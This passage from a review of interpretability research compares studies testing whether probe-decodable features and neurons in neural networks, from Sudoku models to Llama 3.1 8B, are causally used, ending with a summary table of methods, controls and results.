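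Alignment isn't a good measure of decodability either. It ignores how often and how strongly a feature is active, so a feature that is almost never active can rank near the top. The learned mask corrected for this by using the features' activations. Tiwari and colleagues trained it to reproduce the probe's output from as few features as possible, without any information about the model's answers. The 16 features it chose changed almost as many answers as removing the whole probe direction did.

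A sparse probe also selects by activation, so it resembles the mask more than the alignment ranking. On this evidence, a probe can be a fairly good guide to what the model uses, a more favourable conclusion than the title *Decodability is Not Causality* suggests. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the failure only to rankings that leave out activations. Their main comparison covers only one layer, one autoencoder and one task.

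They see further evidence of causal control in the direction of the changes. Deleting the shared features turned 86 of 800 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way. However, the model had said "true" 710 times, so far more answers could change in that direction. The deletion changed 12 percent of the "true" answers and 4 percent of the "false" ones, which is still lopsided but much less so.

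### Decodable but apparently unused

Probes were a worse guide to causal importance in a study of puzzle solving. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) examined a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudokus and mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states, one more often than the other. Probes on either state predicted with 87 to 88 percent accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke the rules of its row, column or box, and with 92 to 95 percent accuracy whether a maze path joined the start to the goal. These figures are impressive only if always guessing the more common label would be much less accurate.

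Rodrigues and Kang then removed what a probe had found. If z is the state and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the altered state is

z − (z · w)w

Removing these directions hardly affected the solutions, and removing random directions had about the same effect. But ablating the entire slower state at every step cut the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points, so the network clearly depended on that state.

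However, removing a probe's direction is a weak test when the state has 512 dimensions. As in amnesic probing, information about broken rules could have survived in other directions. Training a second probe after the removal would show whether it did. The result therefore shows that the network doesn't depend on these particular directions, but the network could still use the information.

Rodrigues and Kang also deleted features of sparse autoencoders. On Sudoku, deleting the 50 most active features lowered accuracy by 3.63 points and deleting 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40, a difference well within chance. They conclude that the network's computation is spread widely across its state. But they ranked the features by how strongly they activated, not by what they encode, so the comparison provides little evidence about decodable features.

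The autoencoder's reconstruction error, rather than the deletions, may have caused most of the damage. The procedure replaces the network's state with an imperfect copy whichever features it deletes. In a copy of the network trained by a different method, accuracy fell by 29.64 points without the top features and by 29.63 points without the random ones. Deleting two different sets of features would be unlikely to do such similar damage, so reconstruction error is the more likely cause. Passing the state through the autoencoder without deleting anything would measure this error. Tiwari and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting only the deleted features' contributions from the original activations.

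### The Sudoku neurons

The clearest positive case also comes from Sudoku. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to fill in a grid one cell at a time. They found 91 neurons in its last MLP layer that respond to "naked singles", empty cells for which only one digit is still possible. Each neuron responds to one particular cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

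Kniazev and Fijalkow found the 91 neurons without using a probe. For each of the layer's 3,456 neurons and each cell, they averaged the neuron's activation separately for boards on which the cell had one possible digit, two, three and so on. They then subtracted the highest of the other averages from the average for one digit. For most pairs of neuron and cell, the gap was close to zero. A small group had distinctly larger gaps, and a cut-off of 3.0 gave the 91 neurons.

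This is close to the first step of sparse probing, so a one-neuron probe for naked singles would probably find the same neurons. However, Kniazev and Fijalkow used activations only to choose neurons within the last MLP layer. They chose that layer for its effect, having already seen that it sharply raised the logits of all nine digits for such a cell. A search of the whole model might also have found neurons that detect naked singles without affecting the next move.

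To test the neurons, they took 1,000 boards with two naked singles and mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The logit of the correct digit in that cell fell by 11.4 on average, and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other naked single rose by 0.66.

The second cell is a good control for general damage, since it was on the same board and the model was ready to fill it too. Kniazev and Fijalkow didn't ablate random neurons, but an arbitrary neuron from the same layer seems unlikely to have such a large effect on one cell and so little on another.

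The neurons' output weights support the result. Each of the 91 neurons raises the logits for its own cell by at least 0.87 (3.0 on average) and has almost no effect on other cells. If these figures are per unit of activation, as they seem to be from the calculation, an activation of about 4 would produce the fall of 11.4.

A neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for a cell by nearly the same amount, so it helps the model choose which cell to fill next, not which digit to put there. Before the last MLP layer, the correct digit already ranked first among the nine for its cell in 98.8 percent of cases.

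Causally important neurons are easier to find in this setting because few cells have a second neuron that could take over, no later attention or MLP layer can compensate, and the concept is almost the same as the model's next move. None of these conditions holds for a neuron for French in the middle of a large language model.

Probe directions in the same model also gave a different result from the one Rodrigues and Kang reported. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained 243 probes to tell whether a given digit was already in a given row, column or box, and in the middle layers the probes made no mistakes. When the model was about to place a digit, they replaced its activations along the three relevant directions with those from the next board, where the digit was already in place. The digit's logit fell by up to 25, and the model's top prediction changed in over 99 percent of cases.

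Rodrigues and Kang only removed a signal, whereas Kniazev and Fijalkow added a false one, which usually has a larger effect. The false signal may also have disturbed the model in ways unrelated to the probes. In the earliest layers, where the probes were less accurate, the same replacement still lowered the logit by 9 to 15 and changed the top prediction in at least 95 percent of cases. Changes of the same size in random directions would have been a useful comparison.

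### Selecting neurons by their effect

A researcher can also start at the other end by ranking neurons by their estimated effect on the output and only then asking what they encode. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. One task was to choose the verb that agrees with a subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They scored each neuron by

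score = (a − a′) × g

where a and a′ are its activations on the two sentences and g is the slope of the logit difference between the verbs. The score estimates the effect of giving the neuron its value from the other sentence, a dose of −1. To make the slopes less noisy, they treated the model's nonlinear steps as fixed when calculating g. Their later tests used the original model.

They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 40 new pairs with two measures. Let m be the average logit difference:

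faithfulness = [m(only the selected neurons intact) − m(all ablated)] / [m(all intact) − m(all ablated)]

completeness = [m(only the selected neurons ablated) − m(all ablated)] / [m(all intact) − m(all ablated)]

Every ablation replaced neurons' activations with their mean. A perfect set of neurons has a faithfulness of 1, because it can perform the task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't perform the task without it. About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough to come close to both values.

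One objection is that ranking neurons by effect guarantees a large effect. Suppose a model has 460,000 neurons, and each neuron's effect on the logit difference is drawn at random from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. Most of these effects cancel, so their total is typically about √460,000 × σ, or 680σ. The 200 neurons with the most positive effects average about 3.6σ each and add up to about 720σ. These 200 could therefore account for the whole logit difference even though they differ from the other neurons only by chance.

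Testing on new sentences only partly answers this objection. It removes the part of a neuron's score that came from luck in the 300 training pairs, but a neuron's effect may be consistent across sentences without being specific to grammar. The faithfulness curve for larger sets of neurons is more informative. In the imaginary model, the effects of the top 2,000 neurons would add up to almost nine times the total, so faithfulness would rise far above 1. If only a few neurons were relevant, it would level off near 1.

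Selecting neurons by their effect is more convincing when the neurons also have a property that the selection didn't use. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5 percent of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. An automatic method had already produced a short description of what activates each neuron, and one description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

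They scaled this neuron by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same kind. For most questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. They had selected the neuron for its contribution to the most likely tokens in general, which guaranteed that scaling it would have some effect, but not this particular one. The result is therefore good evidence that the neuron takes part in the step from a state to its capital.

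For the rest of the case study, Arora and colleagues picked 23 of the 257 neurons that had particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They chose a scaling factor between −4 and 4 for each group, and scaling changed the model's top answer for five of the six. They don't compare these groups with random neurons scaled by the same factors. Because they picked the 23 as good examples, the neurons' 9 percent share of the 257 isn't an estimate of how many important neurons are readable.

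A study that starts from a probe measures what share of decodable neurons are causally important, but a complete version of this method would measure what share of causally important neurons are decodable. These rates can differ widely. Suppose a model has 1,000 decodable neurons and 300 important ones, with 60 in both groups. Then 6 percent of the decodable neurons are important, but 20 percent of the important neurons are decodable. The neurons that regulate a model's confidence are important but hard to decode, so they lower the second rate without affecting the first.

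### The main studies compared

The table includes studies from earlier sections where they bear on the rate. "Selection" means how the researchers chose or ranked the units.

| Study | Unit | Selection | Intervention | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Neurons and feature maps in image networks | Class selectivity | Zeroing one unit | Less selective units | Correlation with damage of 0.095 (digits) and −0.428 (CIFAR-10) |
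| Zhou and colleagues | Feature maps | All units in a layer | Zeroing one unit | Random directions | Over half the units in one layer cost some class more than 10 points |
| Leavitt and Morcos | Feature maps | All units | Training against selectivity | Ordinary training | Accuracy rose or stayed the same, except at very low selectivity |
| Antverg and Belinkov | Dimensions of BERT's hidden state | Two probes and one ranking without a probe | Shifting towards another class | The other rankings | The best ranking for small probes was usually the worst for changing words |
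| Gurnee and colleagues | MLP neurons | Sparse probe for French | Zeroing one neuron | Text in other languages | Loss on French rose 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest |
| Quirke and colleagues | MLP neurons | One-neuron probe for German | Setting to the English average | Earlier checkpoints | One neuron raised the loss by over 10%, most of 229 had no noticeable effect |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | MLP neurons | Sparse probe for wrong answers | Scaling by 0 to 3 | Random neurons | No significant change in wrong answers |
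| Tiwari and colleagues | Autoencoder features | Truth probe, gradient or both | Deleting 16 features | Random features | 6% of answers changed (probe), 12% (both), 1% (random) |
| Rodrigues and Kang | Directions in a recurrent state | Probes for puzzle properties | Removing the direction | Random directions | About the same small effect as the control |
| Kniazev and Fijalkow | MLP neurons in the last layer | Gap in average activation | Mean ablation | Another cell on the same board | Logit fell by 11.4 in the target cell and rose by 0.66 in the other |
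| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons | Estimated effect on the output | Mean ablation | Ablating all the other neurons instead | About 200 neurons nearly account for verb agreement |
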